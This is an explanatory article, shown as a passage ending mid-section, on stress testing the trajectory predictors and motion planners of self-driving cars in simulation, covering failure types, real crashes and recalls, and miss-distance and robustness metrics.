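# Stress testing the trajectory predictors and planners of self-driving cars in simulation

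## What trajectory predictors and planners do, and how they are stress tested

A trajectory predictor is the component of a self-driving car that forecasts the paths of other road users over the next few seconds. A motion planner uses those forecasts to choose the path and speed of the car itself, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Stress testing in simulation means running one or both components in artificial traffic and deliberately searching for circumstances in which they fail. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) argue in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* that driving until failures turn up, as manufacturers do to validate driver assistance systems, is uneconomic for higher levels of automation. They propose deliberately varying the situations the car faces instead. Judging the car's safety on the road from failures found in simulation is harder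 than finding them.

### From a pedestrian to a braking decision

A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, while a pedestrian walks toward the curb. The car's perception software combines lidar, radar and camera data to classify her as a pedestrian and track her position and velocity over time. The trajectory predictor uses this record to compute several possible paths, each with a probability. It might give 0.70 to her stopping at the curb, 0.25 to her crossing at a steady walk and 0.05 to her crossing at a run. These numbers are invented, but the format is typical. The planner then chooses one path and speed for the car. With gentle braking of 3 m/s², the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so if the crosswalk is 25 metres away, the planner has roughly 0.4 seconds to choose between braking gently and driving on. Meanwhile, the perception software updates her position,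 and the predictor and planner run again.

The simplest predictors extend a road user's present velocity in a straight line. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026) describes the progression from these to learned models that also represent lane layout and interactions between road users. Planners can be just as complex, and a complex planner can fail even when every forecast is correct. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the planner in Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. On every cycle, this planner selects one of 14 "scenes", such as lane following or a right turn at a traffic light. The scene runs through stages, such as stopping at the line, creeping forward and cruising through, and each stage calls the routines that compute the points of the path.

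### How a wrong forecast does harm

The predictor's errors affect the car's driving only through the planner, which generally won't slow for a pedestrian unless one of her predicted paths conflicts with the car's own. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that she will stay at the curb, the effect is much the same as if the car had failed to detect her. A later forecast may correct the error, but by then the car may be too close to stop in time.

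Something close to this happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test SUV operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output from its logs. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly switched her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her tracking history at each switch. After each switch, it predicted that she would stay still or, once a label had held for a moment, travel along the lane next to the SUV. It did not predict that she would be fully in the SUV's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

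By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the SUV was about 48 metres from the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before impact. The system limited its own braking to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³, and within those limits it needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct forecast at that moment would therefore have left just enough room. Prediction was only one of several causes. The system was also designed to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and the NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone.

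A less serious case isolates the predictor better. In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards, and a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) said its software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because of the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the two trucks. The company recalled the software, which potentially affected 444 vehicles according to NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator. A simulated test could catch a fault that repeats within minutes, provided the test includes a pickup being towed backwards.

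### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The usual way to grade a predictor is an open-loop test. Engineers feed it a few seconds of recorded traffic and compare its output with what the road users in the recording did next. The recording plays on regardless of the output. Two numbers dominate the grading. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between predicted and actual positions, averaged over the path, and final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the end of the path. For $T$ points in time, with predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and actual positions $p_t$,

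$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat p_T-p_T\rVert.$$

Suppose the pedestrian starts 2.5 metres from the curb and walks straight across at 1.5 m/s. After one, two and three seconds she has covered 1.5, 3.0 and 4.5 metres. One predictor forecasts 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 metres, which means she stops at the curb. Another forecasts 1.5, 4.0 and 6.5 metres, which means she hurries across the road. Both have errors of 0, 1 and 2 metres, so both have an ADE of 1 metre and an FDE of 2 metres. But a planner that receives the second forecast will brake, while one that receives the first may well drive on and hit her.

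When a predictor outputs several paths, testers often report minADE and minFDE, which count only the path with the lowest error. The predictor therefore gets a perfect score if one path matches what happened, even if it gave that path a 1% probability.

Da and colleagues tested 9,059 real-world scenarios and found only a weak relation between a predictor's ADE and the resulting driving performance, which they measured by collisions, jerkiness and travel time. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, which shows that the problem is real. They were arguing for their own metric, though, which is a reason for some caution about how weak the relation is.

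To observe the effect on driving, a tester needs a closed-loop test, in which the planner's output moves the simulated ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic may react. Errors can then compound. If the car fails to slow, it is in a different position a second later, so perception works from a different view and the next forecast starts from there. Closed-loop testing also requires the simulated pedestrians and drivers to behave plausibly in situations that nobody recorded.

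### Writing down the situation

Menzel and colleagues describe driving situations at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. In this example, the parameters are lane width, curve radius and the positions of both vehicles, with the condition that the truck is ahead. A logical scenario may also give each range a probability distribution. A concrete scenario takes one value from each range. Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. A test case is a scenario with pass/fail criteria added, a definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the safety specification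 ISO/PAS 21448.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, point out that the definition of a concrete scenario leaves open whether it fixes only the starting conditions or the whole sequence of events. They distinguish an "attribute-level" concrete scenario, which exists before the run, from a "trajectory-level" one, which is the complete record after it. A closed-loop test has to start from an attribute-level scenario because what happens next depends partly on the ego vehicle. Two planners can therefore start from the same concrete scenario and end up with quite different records.

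### The parts of a stress test

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the parts with a small experiment that simulated a car approaching a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians and no other traffic.

The system under test is the component, or the full driving stack, whose failures the tester wants to find. Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving rule that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and keeps a safe distance. It has no separate predictor and ignores anyone who is not yet in the road. Stress tests usually treat the system as a black box, meaning the tester supplies inputs and observes outputs without using knowledge of the internals. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, say this is often the only feasible option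 for large systems. Kim and colleagues object that black-box methods generate many redundant tests and leave the faulty routine hard to locate, and they built their own scenarios from the scene changes that Apollo's code permits.

The simulator models the road, the other road users, the sensors and the physics around the system under test, and advances the simulation in small time steps. In the crosswalk experiment, it adds noise to the pedestrians' true positions and velocities and passes the noisy values through a tracker before the driving rule receives them.

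Disturbances are the things a test may vary. At every step, Koren and colleagues vary six numbers per pedestrian. Two are the components of her acceleration, and four are the sensor errors in the components of her position and velocity. One version of their search needed 100 steps to cover the crossing, which gives 600 numbers for a single pedestrian, far too many to try every combination. The test also has a probability model of the disturbances. Koren and colleagues use a bell curve centred on a pedestrian who holds her course, though they acknowledge that real pedestrians also respond to things like the car's position.

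The failure event is the condition that counts as a failure, and the tester sets it before the search begins. Koren and colleagues used any collision between the car and a pedestrian. A near miss can also count. In tests of aircraft software, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) uses a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

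Most runs end without a failure, and knowing only that a run didn't fail doesn't show where to search next. Testers therefore define a miss distance, which measures how close the run came to the failure event. In the crosswalk experiment, it is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian when the run ends. A one-metre gap scores better than a ten-metre gap.

The search algorithm picks disturbances, receives a score for the run and picks again. In adaptive stress testing (AST), the algorithm learns by trial and reward, and the reward also favours likely disturbances. Researchers first developed AST to test the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, as *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes, and Koren and colleagues then applied it to cars. In aviation, the term "trajectory predictor" refers to a system that computes the aircraft's own path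 from a flight plan, while in a car the predictor forecasts the paths of other road users.

The last step is to report the results to the developers, and a list of crashes alone is not a useful report. The crosswalk search produced collisions from all three of its starting arrangements. In two of them, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, and they concede that such cases give the designer no insight. In the third, a pedestrian who started farther back walked into the car's path with hardly any change of pace, and the car responded too late because its rule ignored her until she was in the road. This finding suggests extending the car's sensing beyond the curb. Kim and colleagues went further with Apollo. From 20,635 test cases they obtained 520 hazardous behaviours (collisions, cars that stopped moving and unfinished missions), which they traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched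 four of these causes, and those four problems disappeared.

### Three different aims

Two teams can run nearly the same simulation with different aims, of which Corso and colleagues distinguish three. In slightly simplified notation, let $x$ be the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, $p(x)$ its likelihood under the probability model, and $F$ the set of sequences that lead to a failure event.

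Falsification looks for any $x$ in $F$, which is often too easy in traffic. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the self-driving car's lane at the last moment. No planner could avoid the crash, and a search can nearly always construct one like it. Such a result shows that a failure is possible, but not whether it is worth worrying about.

Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest likelihood,

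$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in F}\,p(x).$$

This ranks freak cases lower, but the ranking is only as accurate as the probability model. If the model gives running pedestrians a very low probability, the search will tend to pass over failures that involve them, even at a crosswalk where people often run.

Failure probability estimation measures how often failures occur under the model. The probability $P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr(x\in F)$ covers every failing sequence, not just the most likely.

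These methods can give conflicting results about which car is safer. Suppose car A can fail in exactly one way, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, while car B can fail in a thousand separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Falsification finds a failure in both. Most-likely-failure analysis makes B look better, because its most likely failure is ten times less likely than A's. Yet B fails in about 1 run in 100, a hundred times as often as A.

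The Apollo figures are also easy to misread. The percentage they give (520 divided by 20,635, or 2.5 per cent) mostly reflects how well the search worked, so it is not a failure rate for Apollo. The search kept mutating the scenarios that had scored as most hazardous, and a better search would have raised the percentage without any change to Apollo.

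## Types of failure: from broken trajectories to near misses and collisions

Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours in Apollo, ranging from collisions to cars that never left a stop sign. A search detects only failures that match its failure event, so a tester who searches for collisions will miss the cars stuck at the stop sign. Failures of predictors and planners fall into four groups, which differ mainly in the data a test needs to detect them.

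| Group | Typical test condition | Data the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Consecutive segments of a path do not join | The output alone |
| Well-formed but wrong prediction | The predicted position is too far from the actual one | The output and a record of what happened next |
| Unsafe interaction | Outlines overlap, or the gap falls below a threshold | A simulated world |
| Unsafe or useless plan without contact | The car stands still beyond a time limit | Usually a simulated world, sometimes just the plan and a map |

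These types of failure can overlap. A wrong forecast may cause needless braking, which may cause a rear-end collision, and a tester who counts all three separately would count one event three times.

### Malformed output

A path is malformed if no vehicle could follow it as given, or if the numbers that describe it contradict each other. Aviation supplies exact definitions. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, stress tested the trajectory predictor of an aircraft's flight management system, which computes the aircraft's own path. The path is a chain of pieces, typically a straight segment followed by a turn along a circular arc. Moss considered four failure events:

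- **Arc length mismatch.** The length $\beta$ of a turn disagrees with the length $\alpha r$ calculated from its angle $\alpha$ and radius $r$. A quarter turn with a radius of 10,000 feet, for instance, should be about 15,708 feet long.
- **Tangency kink.** The straight segment runs into the turn at a slight angle. The event occurs if the segment's direction and the tangent of the arc differ by more than 0.001 radians, or about 0.06 degrees.
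- **Disconnection.** One piece ends at a point $e_i$ and the next begins at a different point $p_{i+1}$. The event occurs if $\lVert e_i-p_{i+1}\rVert$ exceeds 10 feet.
- **Wrong course direction.** The course at the end of one piece differs by more than 1 degree from the course at the start of the next.

A path can fail one of these checks and pass another. For example, two pieces may meet exactly and still form a kink. But Moss notes that wrong course directions can arise where pieces are disconnected, so one defect may trigger both events. Moss eventually judged kinks, course directions and the 10-foot disconnection inadequate as failure events, and chose arc length as the main one for the aviation search.

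All four checks need only the predictor's output, so they take little computation and their results don't depend on assumptions about how another pilot would have behaved. But a path that passes all four can still lead through a thunderstorm. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of system, supplied waypoints and winds, collected the path and inspected it, without simulating the aircraft's dynamics.

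The aviation thresholds do not suit cars. Ten feet is about 3 metres, nearly the width of a traffic lane, so a car's path could jump most of the way into the next lane and still count as connected. A more sensible limit would be based on what a car can physically do. If a path gives a position every 0.1 seconds for a car travelling at 10 m/s, the positions should be about 1 metre apart. A gap of 1.5 metres would require the car to reach 15 m/s within a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 50 m/s², which is about five times gravity and far more than a car can manage.

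A related fault is a forecast that doesn't join the road user's past track. In *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed the consequences by using a predictor to drive a simulated car around a roundabout. The predictor received one second of past motion and forecast the next three seconds. The car followed the first 0.1 seconds of the forecast, which then became part of its past, and the predictor ran again. In one run, speed and heading jumped after 1.2 seconds, and the car left the road. Chang and colleagues explain that once a step fails to connect smoothly with the past, the predictor receives a history unlike those in its training data and has difficulty recovering.

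The predictor's average displacement error was 0.57 metres in an open-loop test and 15.56 metres in closed-loop simulations of 100 randomly chosen scenarios. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the forecasts covered three seconds and the simulations five, but the closed-loop error already averaged 4.37 metres within the first simulated second. Chang and colleagues then changed the network to output accelerations, from which they calculated the positions, and blended each new forecast with the previous one. The open-loop error rose only slightly, to 0.65 metres, while the closed-loop error fell to 5.93 metres and the share of runs with a collision fell from 32% to 14%. However, the blending prevents the simulated car from reacting immediately to other vehicles.

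This experiment's results apply more to simulators than to cars on the road. A real car's predictor gets another road user's past from sensors, so it doesn't take its own forecasts as input in this way. But many simulators use predictors to drive the surrounding traffic. If one of those vehicles veers off its path and hits the ego vehicle, the log will show a collision that looks like the planner's failure. The collision rates are also a weak measure because the other vehicles in the experiment replayed recordings and could not get out of the way.

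The predictor's input can also contain broken tracks. A tracker gives each road user an identity number and attaches new detections to it. If the number changes, one vehicle's track splits into disconnected pieces. *Automated Driving Systems Data Acquisition and Processing Platform* (Xia, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened with two test cars whose lidar detected objects reliably only up to 40 to 60 metres away. A vehicle that left this range for long enough and then returned received a new number.

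Xia and colleagues matched the pieces of broken tracks by extending each piece forwards and backwards at constant speed, then comparing positions along the road, speeds and vehicle sizes. They filled each gap with a weighted average of the two extensions, giving more weight to whichever was closer to its known end. This method needs recorded data, because in a moving car the later piece does not exist yet. When the car's software picks up a lost vehicle again, the predictor receives it without its earlier track. The Uber SUV in Tempe had the same problem each time its software reclassified the pedestrian.

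A tester can detect a jump between the past trajectory and the forecast by comparing the predictor's input with its output, but needs a closed-loop simulation to find out whether the jump matters.

### Well-formed but wrong predictions

A smooth, drivable forecast can still be wrong. An open-loop test can detect this, usually by checking whether the final displacement error exceeds a limit. Chang and colleagues count a forecast as missed if the final position is off by more than a set distance lengthways or sideways. Their predictors missed about a fifth of the cases at the roundabout. Here, "miss" means a wrong forecast, not a near miss.

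Three US recalls illustrate such errors on the road. Manufacturers write the defect reports that NHTSA publishes, so these accounts are less independent than the NTSB's reconstruction of the Tempe crash.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the robotaxi company Cruise describes a collision with an articulated city bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The bus pulled out of a stop in front of the Cruise car, which at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and assumed that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Cruise had introduced the fault with a software release on 12 January and replaced the software two days after the collision.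 The recall covered 300 units.

Waymo's two collisions with the towed pickup in Phoenix belong in this group too. According to Waymo, the pickup sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. Like the bus, the pickup and the vehicle towing it were two joined bodies. Waymo had updated all affected vehicles by 12 January 2024, a month before it reported the recall to NHTSA.

The third case involved Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash* (Goytia, 2025) reports that a passenger car came out of a commercial driveway. An unoccupied Zoox robotaxi slowed down and steered right because its software predicted that the car would continue forward. The car stopped to yield instead (Carrier Management, 2025), and the two collided without injuring anyone. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles, and NHTSA (2025)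 describes the triggering situation as another vehicle that slowly approaches at a right angle and stops.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox explains that at speeds above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction. This is different from predicting the wrong path. Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.98 to another car driving on and 0.02 to it stopping. If the car stops, minADE could still be perfect because the correct path was among the predictions, but a planner would probably have treated the road as clear. One stopped car doesn't prove the 0.98 wrong, because such a forecast should fail 2 times in 100. A tester has to collect many forecasts of 0.98 and count how many came true. If the other car stopped in 20 cases out of 100, the predictor was overconfident.

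A check of the output alone would not have flagged the Cruise forecast, since it is ordinary for a bus to continue along the road. A recording of the bus would have been enough to expose the error, because the bus would presumably have slowed down regardless of the car behind it. The Zoox forecast is harder to test because the other driver stopped to yield to the robotaxi, and may have been reacting to how it approached. A recording shows the driver's response to only one approach. A simulated driver could respond to others, but the result would then depend on how realistically the simulated driver yields.

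These recalls are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because all three followed collisions. A wrong forecast does not lead to a recall if the planner brakes in time.

### Near misses and collisions

In an unsafe interaction, the ego vehicle and another road user touch or come too close. Collisions are the simpler case. Chang and colleagues count a collision when the rectangles representing two vehicles overlap. Kim and colleagues also require physical contact in the simulator. If Apollo's planner only predicts a collision and stops the car, they classify the result as a stationary car rather than a collision.

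Counting near misses requires a threshold, which turns a continuous gap into a yes or no. Suppose a tester sets it at 0.5 metres for a crosswalk, and the smallest gaps between the car and a pedestrian in five runs are 0, 0.49, 0.51, 0.9 and 8 metres. The tester records one collision, one near miss and three runs without an event. The run at 0.51 metres is put in the same category as the run at 8 metres, even though it is nearly identical to the near miss at 0.49 metres. Raising the threshold to 1 metre increases the number of near misses from one to three, with no change in what the car or the pedestrians did.

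The count also depends on how the tester measures the gap. If a car 1.8 metres wide passes a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide with their centres 1.6 metres apart sideways, the distance between centres is more than three times the threshold. But the gap between their outlines is only 1.6 − 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.45 metres, which is a near miss. A simulator that records positions only ten times a second can also skip the moment when the gap is smallest, because a car travelling at 11 m/s moves 1.1 metres between recordings.

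The danger of a given gap also depends on speed. If a pedestrian is 0.5 metres in front of a car moving at 1 m/s, the car reaches her position in half a second. At 11 m/s, it takes less than a twentieth of a second. Some near-miss definitions therefore use time or combine several conditions. In aviation, a near mid-air collision requires aircraft to be close both vertically and horizontally, so aircraft that pass 90 feet apart vertically but 600 feet apart horizontally do not qualify. None of these thresholds shows who was at fault or whether the car could have avoided the situation.

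An output-only check can't establish a near miss, because the gap between the car and another road user depends on how both move. A tester can lay the planned path over recorded traffic and measure the gaps, but this assumes that nobody would have reacted to the car. For example, a pedestrian who would have waited at the curb walks into the car in the replay. A closed-loop simulation replaces that assumption with a model of how pedestrians react.

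In the Apollo tests, four of the 15 root causes involved collisions. Cars cutting in accounted for 20 cases and stopped vehicles for 2. The other two causes covered 91 cases, which include both collisions and cases where a car got stuck. Apollo was borrowing a neighbouring lane in 68 of these cases and edging around an object in 23. The total number of collisions is therefore between 22 and 113.

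A planner can cause a collision even when the car has enough distance to stop. In one case, a car driven by Apollo hit a stopped vehicle that its perception software detected reliably only from about 20 metres away. Kim and colleagues calculate that the car needed about 6.5 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 6 m/s². That implies a speed of roughly 8.8 m/s, from which an average deceleration of just 2 m/s² would have stopped the car within 20 metres. They blame the routine that smooths the path for passenger comfort, which prevented full braking. A search that aims only at collisions would find this case but not its cause, which they identified from the planner's internal messages and the simulator's data.

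### Unsafe or useless plans without contact

A planner that never moves the car will pass nearly every test that checks whether it causes collisions. Testers therefore also need to count it as a failure when a car breaks traffic rules, brakes without reason or makes no progress.

Kim and colleagues used two such events besides collision. Immobility means that the car stands still beyond a time limit, apart from intentional parking. Mission failure means that it does not reach its destination in time, or doesn't carry out an order to make an emergency stop or pull over. These two events account for at least 407 of the 520 hazardous behaviours, or 78%:

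| Apollo failure without contact | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Fails to turn at an intersection | 88 |
| Keeps changing the place where it will pull over | 65 |
| Keeps moving after an order to make an emergency stop | 54 |
| Gets stuck before a turn after rerouting | 50 |
| Gets stuck at a stop sign after rerouting | 48 |
| Gets stuck behind another vehicle | 30 |
| Gets stuck at a stop sign without rerouting | 25 |
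| Fails to pull over at an intersection | 25 |
| Fails to pull over because of an obstacle | 13 |
| Fails to reach its destination for other reasons | 6 |
| Gets stuck while turning left | 3 |

Some of these failures come down to a few centimetres. To reach a turn, Apollo sometimes has to cross several lanes, and it plans a change only if the centres of adjacent lanes are close enough together. The limit is half the width of each lane plus a 0.3-metre margin. For 3.5-metre lanes,

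$$\frac{3.5}{2}+\frac{3.5}{2}+0.3=3.8\ \text{metres}.$$

In one test the measured distance was 3.88 metres. Apollo produced no path into the next lane, gave no warning that it couldn't change lanes, and stopped. Someone could have found this error without a simulator by comparing the map with the formula, but they would have needed a reason to make that comparison.

Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only its stop-sign routine can remove the wall. In the stop-sign failure, the car could not complete a lane change and the software calculated a new route, which cleared the planning history. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line. The software therefore selected ordinary lane following instead of the stop-sign routine, and never removed the wall. Standing still at a stop sign is correct for a few seconds, so no single plan reveals the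 fault. A test has to run long enough to show that the car stays stopped when it should have moved on.

Kim and colleagues patched the causes of both failures, along with the changing pull-over position and the trouble with edging around objects. These four causes accounted for 186 cases, more than a third of the total. Other causes need more work to fix. For example, Apollo forbids lane changes near intersections, so it can wait indefinitely behind a stopped vehicle there. Its documentation describes rerouting as a way out, but Kim and colleagues found no way out that worked in this situation.

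The failure counts depend as much on the tests as on the planner. Kim and colleagues covered 30 of the 80 possible scene changes in Apollo 7.0, and each test included just one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction as the ego vehicle. The tests had no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, which probably lowered the number of collisions. Some of the code for the covered scenes also never ran. At right turns with a traffic light, the car was always moving fast enough that Apollo skipped the stage of creeping forward, so the tests could not find any fault in that stage.

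Rule violations are sometimes easier to check. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*, Zoox reports that its vehicles crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. The recall covered 332 vehicles with software in use between March and December 2025. A tester can detect a crossing from only the planned path and a map, but whether it was unnecessary depends on the traffic, because a car may have to cross a line to get around an obstacle.

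Needless braking takes still more judgement to identify. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) acknowledges an earlier Zoox recall, which followed an incident in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. A Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it. According to NHTSA's chronology, a motorcyclist who was speeding up, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. To decide whether braking was needless, a tester can rerun the scenario with the car holding its speed and check whether it would have come too close to the cyclist. The scenario also needs traffic behind the car, because without the motorcycle the same error would seem to affect only passenger comfort.

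## How miss distance is calculated

If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, 5,000 random runs have a 61% chance of finding none. The tester then has 5,000 identical results and no reason to prefer one set of disturbances to another. Finding a failure can take many runs even with a less reliable system. When Moss and colleagues fed random flight plans to their aviation trajectory predictor, the first failure came on run 128.

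Miss distance lets a search rank runs that didn't end in failure. Lee and colleagues let the user define it, and a tester who has no such measure can use a constant instead. AST subtracts the miss distance from the reward of any run that ends without a failure. A constant penalizes all these runs equally, so the search can still learn which disturbances are likely, but not which ones bring the system closer to failing.

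### Distance between a car and a pedestrian

In the crosswalk experiment, Koren and colleagues measured the final gap as a straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If the car ends the run at $(x_c,y_c)$ and the nearest pedestrian at $(x_p,y_p)$,

$$d_{\text{end}}=\sqrt{(x_c-x_p)^2+(y_c-y_p)^2}.$$

The search receives a penalty of 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 points per metre of the miss distance. The total penalty is therefore 20,000 points for a run that ends 10 metres away and 11,000 points for one that ends 1 metre away. Koren and colleagues report that the distance term makes the search converge faster.

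The final distance can rank runs badly, though. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the edge of the road. In one run, the car passes her at 11 m/s with 1.6 metres between their centres, and the run ends two seconds later with the car 22 metres away. In another run, the car stops with its centre 6 metres from hers and stays there. By final distance, the second run is the closer call. The smallest distance over the whole run,

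$$d_{\min}=\min_{t} d(t),$$

gives 1.6 metres for the first run and 6 metres for the second, which is the more sensible order.

Lee and colleagues used the smallest distance between the aircraft in their encounters. They call it a good metric because it falls as the flight paths get closer and reaches a minimum at a near mid-air collision. But they define that collision event by separate limits of 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so a smaller distance doesn't always mean the aircraft were closer to failure. If one aircraft passes 150 feet directly above another, they would have to come 50 feet closer to reach the limit. Two aircraft separated by 90 feet vertically and 510 feet horizontally are about 518 feet apart, but only 10 feet from the limit. The second pair is closer to failure, but straight-line distance ranks the first pair as much closer.

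### The aviation formula

A test of the aviation trajectory predictor has no second aircraft from which to measure a distance. Moss and colleagues instead scored the arc length mismatch, the difference between a turn's stated length $\beta$ and its calculated length $\alpha r$, which they count as a failure above 10 feet. Their miss distance uses the largest difference anywhere on the path and the threshold $h=10$ feet:

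$$d=100\,\log\!\left(\frac{h}{\max|\beta-\alpha r|}\right).$$

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm. The figures here assume natural logarithms, which the "log" function computes in Julia, the programming language used for the work.

| Largest discrepancy | Miss distance $d$ |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 feet | +461 |
| 5 feet | +69 |
| 10 feet | 0 |
| 20 feet | −69 |
| 18,200 feet (3 nautical miles) | −751 |

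The result comes from a ratio of two lengths, so it has no unit. A value of zero or below means failure. The last row shows a failure found by the search, in which two waypoints were only about 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

Halving the discrepancy always adds 69 points to the miss distance, whether the discrepancy falls from 10 feet to 5 or from 0.02 feet to 0.01. The logarithm therefore spreads out the runs that are far from failing and compresses the severe failures. A path with no discrepancy would have an infinite miss distance, so a tester needs to set an upper limit.

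Moss and colleagues add the miss distance to the log-likelihood of the disturbances, and they chose the factor of 100, which has no physical meaning, to bring the two into a similar range. With a much smaller factor, the search would have selected flight plans mostly for their likelihood and given little weight to how close they came to failing.

Negative values let this search distinguish between mild and severe failures. An 11-foot discrepancy scores about −10, so the 3-mile overshoot earns a far larger reward. For their aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues instead give every failure the same reward, and once their search has found one, it concentrates on finding a more likely version.

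### A score for disconnected paths

The same approach works for a disconnected trajectory. The tester compares the largest gap between consecutive segments with the limit. If a path has gaps of 0, 2 and 7 feet and the limit is 10 feet, the logarithmic formula gives $100\ln(10/7)\approx 36$. In an appendix to his thesis, Moss uses a simple subtraction instead. With $e_i$ as the end of one segment and $p_{i+1}$ as the start of the next,

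$$d=10\text{ feet}-\max_i\lVert e_i-p_{i+1}\rVert,$$

which gives 3 feet for the same path.

Both formulas reach zero at a 10-foot gap and rank all paths in the same order, but they space the scores differently. Paths whose largest gaps are 0.01 and 0.1 feet score 691 and 461 on the logarithmic scale, but 9.99 and 9.9 feet by subtraction. The spacing matters in AST because the search weighs the score against likelihood. For example, Moss's formula for kinks subtracts the largest kink from 0.001 radians, so every path that passes scores between 0 and 0.001. Without rescaling, almost any difference in log-likelihood would outweigh that score.

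For a car, the tester could replace the gap with the acceleration the path requires. With a limit of 8 m/s², roughly that of hard braking on a dry road, the miss distance would be 8 m/s² minus the largest acceleration anywhere on the path. This works as a miss distance even though it is measured in m/s² and not metres. The impossible path described earlier, which requires 50 m/s², scores −42 m/s².

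### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) takes account of speed as well as distance. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For a car that follows another in the same lane at a gap $g$,

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{g}{v_{\text{ego}}-v_{\text{lead}}}\quad\text{if } v_{\text{ego}}>v_{\text{lead}},$$

and it is infinite otherwise. If the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s and the car 20 metres ahead travels at 10 m/s, the TTC is 4 seconds. If the car ahead is standing still, the TTC is 1.3 seconds. Since the value changes at every step, a search would normally use the smallest TTC of the run. A tester who counts anything under 1.5 seconds as a failure can subtract 1.5 from it, so that negative values again mean failure.

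TTC also fails to distinguish some dangerous runs from safe ones. Two cars driving 2 metres apart on a motorway have an infinite TTC as long as their speeds match, even though they could crash if the front car brakes slightly. A pedestrian who crosses the car's path and will clear its rear corner by 10 centimetres also has an infinite TTC, as does one walking away from the road. Capping TTC at, say, 10 seconds makes the values finite, but all these runs still get the same score. Adding the smallest distance as a second term would separate them.

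### Robustness of a requirement

Some requirements don't concern the distance between road users. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds.

The robustness of a requirement measures how far a run is from violating it. A positive value means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative value shows by how much it falls short. Under the usual rules, "always" takes the value at the worst moment and "eventually" takes the value at the best one. "And" takes the lower of two values, while "or" takes the higher. If $d_{\text{goal}}(t)$ is the distance to the goal in feet, the example becomes

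$$\rho_{\text{goal}}=\max_{0\le t\le 100}\bigl(10-d_{\text{goal}}(t)\bigr).$$

A car that gets within 4 feet of its goal scores +6. A car that stays stuck at a stop sign 60 feet from its goal scores −50, although it could count as perfectly safe under a miss distance for collisions.

Robustness also solves the problem with straight-line distance between aircraft. To avoid a near mid-air collision, two aircraft must at every moment have either enough horizontal separation $d_h$ or enough vertical separation $d_v$. In feet,

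$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\bigl(d_h(t)-500,\;d_v(t)-100\bigr).$$

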